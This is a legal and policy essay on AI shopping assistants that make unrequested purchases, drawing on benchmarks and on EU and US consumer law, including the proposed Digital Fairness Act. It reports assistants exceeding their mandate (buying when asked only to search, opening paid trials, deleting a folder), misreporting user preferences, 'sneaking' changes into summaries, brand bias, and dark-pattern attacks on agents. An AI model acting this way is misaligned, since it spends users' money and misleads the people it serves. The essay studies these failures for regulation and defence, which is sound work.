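Suppose an assistant asks during set-up how it should handle payments. The option to let it shop automatically is a large blue button, while the option to have it ask each time is small grey text underneath. The designer may also have preselected the automatic option, so that a user who just presses "continue" accepts it.

These devices work very well on AI assistants. *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants a choice between the narrowest permission a task required, a broader one, and refusal. On a neutral screen, an assistant built on the Chinese model Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose the narrowest permission 82% of the time. When the screen both highlighted and preselected the broader option, that assistant chose the narrowest permission only 26% of the time, and one built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did so 40% of the time. Nearly all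 the tasks still succeeded, so a user who looked only at the result would not have noticed that the assistant had granted a broader permission than necessary.

People choosing settings for themselves may do better. In *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), 200 people carried out ordinary tasks on web pages containing dark patterns, and the patterns worked in 31% of attempts. Those pages belonged to shops and similar sites, so the figure is only a rough guide to how people would respond to a provider's set-up screen.

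The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive suits this situation because the user makes a decision on a screen the provider designed, and that decision is closely connected with later purchases. If a misleading screen is likely to change what the average consumer chooses, an authority can act before anyone has lost money.

Even a fair request for approval offers limited protection. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 kinds of dark pattern on assistants including Operator, then had people supervise the best performer. Supervision helped, but it narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load. A user who has approved forty harmless steps will probably not read the next request carefully, and may welcome an option to turn the requests off.

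### Assistants that change the task

The best-known measurement of manipulative behaviour by AI models is *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). It put 660 prompts in six categories to 14 models and used three other models to judge the 9,240 answers. The most common category was "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text that the user asked the model to summarise or rephrase. It occurred in 79% of conversations on average, ranging from 52% for GPT-4o to 94% for two Gemini models.

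The researchers designed the prompts to provoke the behaviour, so the 79% figure does not estimate how often a model distorts an ordinary summary. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and they only produced text. Softening a paragraph differs from buying eggs, though in both cases the user gets something other than what they asked for.

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) asked an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to buy a product that was best on two qualities, such as a laptop's low weight and long battery life, without giving either priority. In 86 of 100 attempts, the assistant bought whichever of the products it had inspected was best on the quality mentioned first. It sometimes said that the user wanted to prioritise that quality.

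The complaint is mostly about bad execution, and calling it a dark pattern stretches the term. Cuvin and colleagues define dark patterns as deliberate, and nobody at OpenAI gains when a customer gets a lighter laptop with a weaker battery. European law doesn't require intent, but it does require a commercial practice that distorts a consumer's decision. Here the consumer made no further decision after giving the instruction.

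The case would be different if the change benefited the provider. *DarkBench* also measured "brand bias", in which a chatbot favours its developer's own products, and found it in 29% of conversations on average but 64% for GPT-4. If an assistant with a similar bias bought its provider's products for users who had asked for the best on the market, the case would resemble case E, where the merchant pays the provider commission. A regulator could then point to the provider's motive and test any representation that the assistant shops impartially against what it bought.

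### Merchants' pages that catch assistants

A merchant's dark pattern is the clearest way for an assistant to run up an unrequested charge. Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, gave five assistants 45 shopping tasks on a mock shop. In one version the shop slipped a donation into the cart. In another it inflated the total by 20%. When the researchers warned the assistants only that websites might be untrustworthy, every assistant that reached the altered checkout went ahead, every time. The researchers then added specific rules, including one to check the cart for items the user had not requested:

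| Model behind the assistant | Went ahead with the added item, despite the rules | Went ahead with the inflated total, despite the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 26% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 90% |

The rules worked fairly well for the donation, but GPT-5.1 completed only 9% of the tasks with them, compared with 53% with the general warning. In some cases it removed the unwanted item from the cart and finished the purchase, although its instructions were only to stop if something was wrong. Most users would be grateful, but strictly speaking this was also an unrequested action.

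Case B closely resembles an example in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a pop-up with a prominent button for a free trial, which later charges the saved card, and a tiny cross to close it. They tested six assistants on mock websites with various dark patterns. When a single pattern was present, the assistants fell for it 41% of the time on average.

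In *DECEPTICON*, dark patterns worked on AI assistants more often than on people overall. On the researchers' own pages, they worked on assistants in 60% to 79% of attempts, about twice the human rate or more. Hidden or preselected extras, however, worked on the best assistant 50% of the time and on people 54.5% of the time, so unrequested add-ons are apparently hard for anyone to spot. The largest differences were for other patterns, such as claims about what other customers were buying, which worked on people 18% of the time and on assistants between 60% and 94% of the time.

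Researchers disagree about whether better models will solve the problem. Cuvin and colleagues found that larger versions of one model fell for dark patterns more often, with rates rising from 38.5% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest. This may be partly because the smallest model often failed before a dark pattern could affect it. In roughly half or more of its attempts, it neither completed the task nor fell for the pattern.

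Li and colleagues found the opposite trend in newer models. Their mock marketplaces used eight kinds of commercial steering, such as sponsored listings and preselected extras, none of which involved false statements. Across five model families, the share of attempts that ended with the best product for the user fell from 78.6% to 17.3% under steering. On the general shopping site, GPT-5 with little reasoning never chose the best product under steering. GPT-5.6 Sol chose it 51.7% of the time with little reasoning and 90% of the time at a high reasoning setting. But at that high setting, GPT-5.6 Sol never bought the best product in 50 attempts on a site with 88 pages of results, where it stopped at the first page each time.

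Most of the failures in *CAVEAT* gave the user a worse product rather than an unrequested one. The exceptions came from preselected extras and upgrades, which on their own lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of best purchases from 100% to 90%. Sponsored listings lowered it to 63.3%. The 10-point drop is modest for these tests, but an unrequested charge on one order in ten would annoy most customers.

Providers can already reduce the risk considerably. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) presents a defence that checks for unauthorised consequences before each action and removes their cause, for example by taking an automatically added warranty out of the cart before checkout. The defence reduced the share of single patterns that an assistant built on GPT-5.6 Luna fell for from 29.5% to 4.5%. On pages that combined several patterns, the rate dropped from 54.4% to 14.7%, and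 the assistant completed more of its tasks. The tests used mock websites, and merchants will adapt. Still, a provider whose assistant keeps buying unwanted warranties will find it increasingly hard to argue that it could not have prevented this, which matters for both professional diligence in Europe and the American unfairness test.

Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive is the best European rule to use against a merchant over preselected extras. A trader must get the consumer's express consent to any payment beyond the main price. If the trader instead relied on a default option that the consumer had to reject, the consumer can get the extra payment back, however small it is and whether or not anyone was misled. If an assistant buys the right shoes for €60 and leaves a preselected €9 insurance policy in place, the user is entitled to the €9. The UK has an equivalent rule. In case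 A, a European buyer could have reclaimed the $3 priority fee and the $3 tip if the checkout had preselected them.

Article 22 is less helpful if the assistant ticked the box itself, because the merchant would argue that this was express consent. The consumer could then argue that the page was an unfair commercial practice. The test is whether the page would mislead the average consumer, so a page designed to trick people remains unlawful even when it tricks software. But a merchant could lawfully use a design that misleads most assistants but not most people. The claims about other customers' purchases in *DECEPTICON* came close to that. A court could consider how the page affects the average consumer who shops through an assistant, since the directive already adjusts its benchmark for practices aimed at a particular group. However, the merchant would have to be aiming at assistants, which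 may be hard to prove.

### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act seems the natural rule for unrequested actions by AI assistants. It forbids providers of online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions". A breach doesn't require a purchase or financial loss.

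Its first limit is that it applies only to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information for their users and disseminate it to the public at their request, as social networks and marketplaces do. A shop that sells only its own goods is not a platform, and neither is the file converter in case B. An assistant that drafts letters and fills shopping baskets for one user doesn't normally publish anything. Its provider might also run a platform, such as a public gallery of users' creations, but the permission screen for payments would not be part of that platform.

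The second limit is that Article 25(2) excludes practices "covered by" the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A marketplace like Instacart would be a platform if it operated in the EU, but a misleading checkout is a commercial practice towards consumers, so the directive governs it. A screen that pushes users into sharing their emails with an assistant would usually come under the GDPR. If "covered by" is read broadly, Article 25 adds nothing to any of the five cases.

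Article 25 does apply to some decisions that have little to do with buying. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because X sold "verified" badges without properly checking who was behind the accounts. The badges misled readers who were trying to judge whether an account was genuine. In a policy brief on the Digital Fairness Act, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) call the relation between Article 25 and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive unclear, and say the Digital Services Act's rules on dark patterns give consumers no "concrete and actionable rights" against platforms. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend a similar ban to every trader with an online interface.

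### ChatGPT's status under the Digital Services Act

ChatGPT now falls under the Act's strictest supervision, but as a search engine. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated it a Very Large Online Search Engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that 159.1 million people there use ChatGPT's search function. They explain that the Act's definition covers services that can search more or less the whole web, which ChatGPT has been able to do since it gained web access.

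The designation does not bring ChatGPT under Article 25, because that article binds online platforms and not search engines. From January 2027, however, it will require OpenAI to assess and reduce the systemic risks from its service and "related systems", and to submit to independent audits. Under Article 34, these risks include negative effects on fundamental rights, among them the high level of consumer protection promised by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. An assistant that regularly bought things without being asked could plausibly create such a risk.

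It is less certain that the duties cover the part of ChatGPT that buys things. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", since chatting doesn't necessarily involve searching the web. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system. The case seems at least as strong for shopping, because an assistant looking for the cheapest eggs starts with a search. OpenAI could reply that paying is a separate function, which the user can switch off and still search.

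Even if the duties apply, Fowler's eggs would be only one case in the statistics, because a systemic risk has to be large. An assessment is supposed to reduce future harm across the service and doesn't refund anyone. Albert, Sax and Helberger report that three rounds of risk assessments by large platforms rarely dealt meaningfully with the risks of the platforms' own designs, and tended to concentrate on bad actors posting illegal content. An assessment of shopping by assistants could similarly cover fraudulent merchants at length and the assistant's own mistakes only briefly.

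### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act applies whether or not the provider is a platform. Its dates have changed, because the EU legislature postponed the rules on high-risk systems in 2026:

| Provision | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50 | Transparency | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marking the output of systems already on the market) |
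| Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery) |

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or be meant to, and must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause "significant harm", or be reasonably likely to, and the harm must result from the manipulation. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

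In case A the claim fails because Operator used no technique to influence Fowler, who made no decision to buy. The small loss, $31.43, would be another obstacle. Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, financial loss can count as harm, but its severity, duration and reversibility matter, and a single grocery bill is a very minor loss.

A lawyer could try to add up many small losses, since Article 5 also covers harm to a group of people. At the earlier hypothetical rate of 10,000 unwanted orders a month, users would together lose $314,300 a month. The guidelines treat the scale of the harm as relevant, so the total might help the lawyer's case. But repeating a mistake doesn't make it manipulative, so the lawyer would still need to identify a technique that Article 5 prohibits.

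The ban fits the provider's permission request better, at least when the assistant makes the request. An ordinary settings page with a large blue button is hardly an AI technique, but an assistant that keeps telling a lonely user how much more it could do with access to their savings might be using one. Under the Act's recitals, which explain the purpose of its articles, the provider need not have intended significant harm. If the user then lost several thousand euros, the threshold of significant harm would not be very hard to meet.

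A separate ban in the same article covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but no manipulative or deceptive technique. Under the recitals, harm can accumulate over time, so a charge of €20 a month might eventually cause significant harm to someone living on a small pension. But in case B the assistant opened a trial without involving its user, and there is no sign that it exploited anyone's situation.

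A practice that causes losses too small for Article 5 can still be unlawful, because the recitals describe the article's bans as complementary to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which sets no minimum loss. Breaching Article 5 can get a product removed from the market and cost its maker 7% of turnover, so it is reasonable for the article to require more than a $31 loss.

### Transparency and human oversight

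Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems so that people dealing with them know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that computers can detect. Article 50 sets no minimum harm, so it applies however small the purchase. But disclosure would not have helped Fowler, who already knew that Operator was software. A message saying that it was about to buy eggs would have been useful, but Article 50 doesn't require one. It also doesn't require an assistant to report what it has bought or signed up for, which is what the user in case B needed.

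Article 14, on human oversight, is much more relevant to unrequested actions. A provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its decisions and stop it. If applied to a shopping assistant, these requirements would describe well what a careful provider should offer.

Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. The Act classifies systems by use, and its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, exam marking, creditworthiness checks and border control, but not shopping. In 2024, few people let software spend money for them. An AI system that decides whether a bank lends someone money is high-risk, while an assistant that applies for the loan on the customer's behalf probably isn't, although the customer may end up with the same debt.

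Oversight duties could be extended to any assistant that can spend money, but high-risk status would require risk management, technical documentation and an assessment before sale as well as a stop button, which is arguably excessive for a program that orders groceries. A narrow duty to confirm payments would give users most of the benefit. Tang and colleagues' results also suggest that a right to supervise protects users less than it appears to, since supervisors get tired and miss things.

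### Amazon Prime and the American subscription statute

American law has no general statute on dark patterns, but it has a fairly strict one on subscriptions. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 applies when an online seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying, as with a free trial that becomes a paid plan. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms before obtaining the customer's billing information, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The eggs fall outside the statute because they were a single purchase. Their low price is irrelevant, since the statute sets no minimum loss.

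The largest case under the statute concerned Amazon's Prime membership. The FTC sued in June 2023, alleging that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent. During checkout, the option to buy without joining Prime was harder to find, and some buttons that completed a purchase didn't make clear that the customer was also joining. The FTC quoted internal documents in which an employee called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world". The cancellation process, which Amazon's staff had named "Iliad" after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War, took four pages and six clicks.

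Shortly before the trial in September 2025, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the statute by taking billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Within days of the trial's opening, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement included a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon must also offer a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. The refunds average about $43 a person, not much more than Fowler's eggs cost. Few customers would have fought Amazon for two years over that amount, but a public authority could do so on behalf of all of them.

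The statute helps an American user in case B most if the file converter broke it. The site broke the disclosure rule if it asked for the card before it mentioned the $20 monthly charge. It also broke the statute if it made the subscription hard to cancel. In either case, it makes no difference that an assistant typed in the card number.

If the page was clear and came in the right order, the dispute is about consent. The statute requires the consumer's consent to be "informed", and this consumer knew nothing about the transaction. The FTC's cases about children's purchases support the user, because the agency insisted on consent from the account holder. The converter would respond, as it would to an unfairness claim, that it couldn't tell its new customer was software. The strength of that defense would again depend on what was in its records.

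The statute binds the business that charges the customer, so it mostly doesn't cover the assistant's provider. Against the provider, the FTC is left with its general power over unfair practices. The user can't sue under the statute, since only the FTC and the states enforce it.

State laws add some protection. In California, products sent under an automatic renewal without the customer's affirmative consent count as gifts, though this rule is unlikely to cover access to a file converter. The state also requires a reminder before a free trial ends, but only if the trial lasts more than 31 days, so a two-week trial would not require one. The FTC adopted a stricter national rule on subscriptions in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required step.

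The Prime settlement also offers a way to identify people who never wanted a subscription. Amazon had to automatically refund up to $51 to customers who had joined through the disputed screens and had used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. The converter's records would show that the user in case B converted one file and never came back.

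## The proposed EU rules for agents that conclude contracts

The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 as COM(2026) 1100, would often require a shopping assistant to ask its user before it spends money. Neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act requires this. Two articles of the proposal concern software that concludes contracts for consumers. Article 26 would place duties on the company that offers the software, and Article 27 would adapt the rules on pre-sale information to sales in which both sides use software. The proposal is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments still have to agree on a text, and they may change it considerably.

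### How the agent rules came about

When Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, called for rules on AI agents in 2025, the debate about the EU's Digital Fairness Act was mostly about manipulative websites, influencers and addictive apps. MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025) summarises his warning that the reform paid little attention to the "agentic turn" in commerce, and that leaving agents out could expose consumers to harm and leave the companies that build agents unsure of the law. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025) reports that Busch mainly wanted existing consumer law adapted to transactions carried out by machines, with AI agents explicitly mentioned in the Act.

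Consumer groups asked for something similar. DECO, the Portuguese consumer association, complained in its *Position Paper DFA* (2025) that people who deal with chatbots and virtual assistants often don't realise they have made a contract. It wanted explicit consent mechanisms suited to digital settings. BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, called for clearer rules on AI contracting in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and mentioned the unexpected actions of systems that will soon manage consumers' contracts by themselves.

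The European Commission's proposed rules for agents are part of a much larger reform. The Act would turn the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into a regulation and add a chapter on "digital fairness" that contains the new duties. References to the directive in other EU laws would count as references to the regulation. The Act would also keep the directive's blacklist of unfair practices, so consumers should still not have to pay for unsolicited supplies.

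### Which assistants the rules cover

Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can act and take decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. This definition is independent of the AI Act's, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Czech journalist Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that, in the law firm Bristows' view, Article 3 may therefore also cover simple shopping tools with fixed rules. In 2025, another law firm, Freshfields, had given devices that reorder their own printer ink as an example of automated contracting.

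A separate definition makes sense because a consumer with an unwanted delivery shouldn't have to prove how the software works, and a provider could otherwise spend months arguing about whether its program counts as AI. The definition also depends on what the software can do, so an assistant remains covered even if its user approves each purchase. Operator would have qualified in case A, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before buying and Fowler wanted only a search.

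Article 26 would bind traders that make such systems available to consumers. These include retailers with their own shopping assistants and providers of independent assistants that buy from many shops, according to the law firm William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026). Freshfields' *Navigating the EU's Digital Fairness Act* says the Act would apply to any trader that targets EU consumers, wherever it is based. Small companies would have the same duties as large ones, though authorities would consider their size when setting a penalty.

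Article 26 does not cover financial services, so the duty to offer a choice about approval would not apply to an assistant that takes out a loan or an insurance policy for its user, even though it could do far more damage than one that buys eggs. Other EU laws on credit and insurance would still protect the user, but they were not written with such assistants in mind.

### Three levels of approval

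The provider must give consumers accessible and understandable tools for setting limits on the assistant. When consumers first use it, they must actively choose one of three settings:

- Always ask: the consumer approves every contract the assistant proposes.
- Sometimes ask: the consumer approves only contracts that meet criteria the consumer has set, such as a price above a certain limit. The criteria can also include how long the choice remains valid.
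- Never ask: the assistant concludes contracts without approval.

The provider then confirms the choice on a durable medium (something the consumer can keep and consult later, such as an email). The consumer can change the setting at any time. Whenever the assistant has to ask for approval, it must first present the key pre-contractual information, including the price and the identity of the merchant.

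The confirmation could help in a dispute. A consumer who chose "always ask" and later finds an unapproved order on a card statement would have written evidence of that choice. Without it, the consumer may have only a vague memory of a set-up screen that the provider has since redesigned.

The duty to show the price must also require the price to be accurate. In case A, Operator displayed a total almost $12 too low. If it had asked for approval of that total, Fowler might have agreed and would still have had good grounds for complaint.

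Sensible criteria can be hard to write. Consumers who ask to approve anything above €50 may not realise that the rule applies to each contract rather than to their total spending. An assistant could place three €40 orders in a day and spend €120 without asking. To prevent this, the provider would have to offer a daily or monthly limit. An expiry date would help people who give a permission and forget about it, as the shopper with the $80 ceiling did.

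Article 27 eases the information duties where both sides of a sale use automated systems. Busch had argued that shops selling to assistants through an API could not comply with rules written for screens, so the duties probably had to change. The risk is that no human sees the terms before the sale. A consumer who chose "always ask" would still see the price and merchant in the request for approval, but one who chose "never ask" might see neither until the order had gone through.

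### Assistants that serve two masters

A user may reasonably expect an assistant to look for the best deal, but a merchant may be paying the provider to recommend something else. According to Dolejš, Busch sees the proposed disclosure duty as a way to stop AI agents from becoming "double agents".

Article 26(4)(b) covers contracts that the provider is paid to propose, or where it has another conflict of interest involving the merchant. The assistant must disclose the payment or conflict and get the consumer's approval, even if the consumer chose "never ask". The recitals give sponsored suggestions and a merchant's product preferences as examples. William Fry's article for Legal 500 compares this requirement to the duty of loyalty, under which a human agent must put the principal's interests first.

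An assistant funded by subscriptions could make purchases without asking the user, while one that earns commissions would have to ask before each purchase that earned its provider a commission. ChatGPT Wallet initially takes no cut of purchases, so commissions would not prevent OpenAI from offering automatic shopping if it launched the service in Europe on those terms. If OpenAI later charged merchants for recommendations, its assistant would have to interrupt users more often. Providers would therefore have a good reason to charge users instead, although some might prefer to earn commissions and accept the interruptions.

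Disclosure only partly solves the problem. In case E the consumer would learn that the merchant pays commission on the €75 shoes, but not necessarily that the assistant had passed over a suitable pair at €60. The steering happens during the assistant's search, and the consumer sees only the result. If a provider takes commission on nearly everything, its users will also see the notice with nearly every purchase and probably stop reading it.

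The clause does not suit a shop's own assistant well. A supermarket has an interest in what its assistant sells, and so does a printer manufacturer whose devices order its own ink. On a broad reading, both would need confirmation for every order, even from customers who had signed up to avoid confirming each one. Those customers know whose software they are using, so Parliament and the Council could limit the clause to conflicts of interest that a consumer would not expect. The clause would still cover case E.

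### The cases under each setting

Suppose a consumer who chose "sometimes ask" wants to approve any contract above €50. Article 26 would then require approval as follows:

| Case | Always ask | Ask above €50 | Never ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: eggs for $31.43 | Yes | No | No |
| B: free trial, then €20 a month | Yes | Unclear | No |
| D: letter sent and folder deleted | No, because there is no contract | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
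| E: €75 shoes with a commission | Yes | Yes | Yes, because of the commission |

In case A, only the "always ask" setting would have helped Fowler. The eggs cost well under the €50 limit, so an assistant on either of the other settings would not have had to ask, even though its task was only to search. The settings determine when an assistant must seek approval, but do little to define what the user has asked it to do. A consumer could argue that turning off approvals only allows the assistant to complete requested purchases without interruption. That seems the better reading, and William Fry likewise describes the agent as acting alone "within its mandate". A provider would reply that anyone who chooses "never ask" accepts some surprises. The consumer would then probably have to rely on the general test of professional diligence.

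In case B, "always ask" should produce a request that mentions the €20 monthly charge as well as the free period. The €50 price limit is harder to apply because the trial is free and each payment is below the limit, but the total reaches €60 in the third month. A careful provider would let consumers require approval for all subscriptions, whatever they cost.

Another part of the Act would help the user in case B more than these settings would. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) contains researchers' assessments of the proposal, collected for journalists by the Science Media Center Germany. In it, Busch welcomes a rule that consumers must get a reminder when a free trial ends and must expressly confirm before a paid contract begins. The user who wanted one file converted would then owe nothing if they stayed silent, no matter who had opened the trial.

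But Busch points out that the rule covers only free trials, so a company could avoid it by charging €1 for the first month. Busch wants Parliament and the Council to close this gap, which seems an easy improvement because a token price doesn't protect consumers.

An assistant that manages the user's inbox could also undermine the rule on trials by reading the reminder and confirming the subscription itself. Under "always ask" it would need approval first, since the confirmation creates a paid contract. Under "never ask" the company could argue that the assistant's confirmation counts as the consumer's. Courts would then have to decide whether software can expressly acknowledge a duty to pay, which is also unclear for the order button.

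Case D falls outside all three settings. Deleting files does not conclude a contract, so even a consumer who wants to approve everything could lose the folder. The letter might be covered if it accepted the landlord's offer of a new lease. But a letter giving notice would end the tenancy without concluding a new contract, so the assistant could do serious legal harm without triggering the duty to ask.

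Article 26 works best in Case E. The price limit would require approval for these shoes even if the provider earned no commission, and the commission requires approval whatever setting the consumer chose. If the assistant had misread €60 as €75 and its provider had no interest in the sale, a consumer who chose "never ask" would lose this protection. The consumer would still have the right of withdrawal, since the recitals state that using an agent does not waive consumer rights.

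### When the assistant ignores the setting

If a consumer chooses "always ask" and the assistant buys eggs anyway, an authority would not have to show that the provider distorted a decision by the average consumer, because Article 5(4)(c) makes a breach of the digital fairness chapter an unfair commercial practice in itself. Current European law does require this proof, which is its main weakness in case A, where Fowler made no decision to buy.

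The provider could still deny that it had breached Article 26. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for approval, and a provider in its position might argue that the law only requires it to offer the three settings and build software that normally respects them, so a single malfunction would not be a breach. The consumer would reply that offering a choice means little if the software ignores it, and that the duty to present the price before approval applies to each contract. The consumer has the better argument, particularly because current law can already treat a single unintended mistake as an unfair practice. The legislature could remove the doubt by requiring the provider to ensure that the assistant follows the chosen setting.

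The contract with the grocer is probably valid. Article 26 places its duties on the provider, and the directive the Act would replace leaves the validity of contracts to national law. The Commission intends to carry over that directive's substance, so national courts would still have to decide whether the order binds the consumer. A merchant to whom the order looked ordinary would have the stronger case.

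William Fry's article in Legal 500 supports this reading. It describes the proposal as based on the premise that an agent following a consumer's instructions acts for the consumer, and compares it to an American ruling about Comet, the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held, on the record before it, that under the US computer crime statute the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. Neither the premise nor the ruling settles what happens when an agent departs from its instructions, as Operator did.

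The consumer's chosen setting could still matter in a dispute with the merchant, because under national law it would be evidence of what the consumer had permitted. However, the provider sends the confirmation to the consumer, not the shop, so a grocer could hardly have known that approval was missing. If the shop runs the assistant itself, it knows the setting and whether anyone approved the order, so it would struggle to claim that it relied on an unapproved order in good faith.

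The consumer would therefore normally pay the grocer and claim the money from the provider. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a breach of the new duties is directly linked to the remedies for unfair practices, which under current law include compensation. A consumer in case A could claim the $31.43, perhaps minus an amount for eggs already eaten. This is close to the solution that seemed fairest for unsolicited supply, where the innocent merchant keeps its payment and the provider covers the loss. But the consumer would have to make the claim and go to court if the provider refused. An automatic refund would be much more useful for small sums.

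Member states must implement the EU's new directive on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, by 9 December 2026. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people, even without proof of fault. It does not make the company repay money the agent loses.

The European Law Institute's model rules could release the consumer from the contract, and Busch has also called for legislation on that point. Article 26 is mostly meant to prevent unrequested purchases. Prevention is probably more useful, since few people will go to court over a purchase as small as eggs, but someone whose assistant books a €2,000 flight will care a great deal about whether the contract binds them.

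### Deceptive design by any trader

Article 10 forbids traders to design or run online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The ban includes tricking consumers into choosing "never ask", which would leave the duty to offer three settings with little effect. Its wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but it applies to every trader with an online interface, including the file converter in case B and the provider of an assistant that publishes nothing.

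Annex I also blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Dolejš counts 62 of them, including ten dark patterns. One of these dark patterns is giving consumers the impression that the highlighted option is the only one available. A set-up screen with a large blue button for automatic shopping and small grey text for everything else comes close, and if the text were faint enough, an authority could find the screen unfair without applying the general test. Preselecting "never ask" would also break Article 26, which requires the consumer to choose actively.

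A provider might instead accept the consumer's choice and then suggest every week that approvals are a nuisance. Article 29 could apply, because it bans any conduct that undermines compliance with the digital fairness chapter, including through interface design (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). One reminder that the setting exists would surely be lawful. It is less obvious when persuasion becomes circumvention, and providers will probably test the limit.

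Like the current law, Article 10 refers to deceiving consumers, so a merchant could still argue that a page is lawful if it misleads AI assistants but few people. The Commission could respond fairly quickly, because Article 10 would let it add deceptive designs to the blacklist by delegated act, which does not need the full legislative procedure. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power and would extend it to the whole blacklist. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a familiar dispute over how far the power can go, since the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law to the legislature.

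The relationship between the Digital Fairness Act and the Digital Services Act may need another look. The Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative interfaces does not apply to practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and references to that directive would become references to the Digital Fairness Act. But the introduction to the statements by Busch and colleagues reports that the Digital Services Act is meant to take precedence where the two Acts overlap. Read literally, these rules could leave a marketplace's deceptive checkout covered by neither Act. No court is likely to accept that result, but the legislature could avoid the argument by adding a sentence.

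### Reactions and timetable

Busch calls the Act the largest reform of consumer law in 20 years and thinks that, at first sight, it fits well with existing law, in particular because it covers shopping agents and other subjects that the Digital Services Act and the AI Act leave out. Busch is not a detached observer, since the Commission's impact assessment cites Busch's work on agents, so the criticism of the rule on free trials is perhaps more informative than the praise.

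European Digital Rights, an association of digital rights groups, is less satisfied. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) credits the Commission's team with years of serious work but objects that the proposal leaves users with too much to do. The objection applies quite well to Article 26. Consumers must choose a setting before they have used the assistant, think of suitable criteria, and remember to revise them. The law can't remove this work entirely, because only consumers know what they want to buy, but it could make "always ask" the default and let people relax it once they have seen how the assistant behaves.

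Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warns that one of the Act's rules could become the new cookie banner. The same could happen to the choice of setting if every shop's assistant requires one before answering a question. Many people would click "never ask" just to dismiss the screen. A setting that consumers could save once and use with several assistants would reduce this risk.

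The German trade site RETAIL-NEWS reports that the retail association HDE and the digital industry association Bitkom criticised the European Commission's additional requirements, amid warnings about bureaucracy and legal uncertainty. Retailers have some reason for concern about Article 26, because a small shop that adds a purchasing assistant to its website would have to provide the settings and confirmations itself, though it could presumably buy software with these functions built in. A shop would find it harder to resolve the uncertainty about the conflict-of-interest clause, which affects whether its assistant may ever sell without asking.

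Sibony and colleagues left AI agents out of their first assessment of the proposal and want to examine later whether it gives consumers a high level of protection there. The Commission's main estimate of the benefits can't be used to judge this, because it covers everything from subscription traps to in-game currencies. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026), the Act and a companion proposal on enforcement could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year. The companion proposal would allow the Commission to fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

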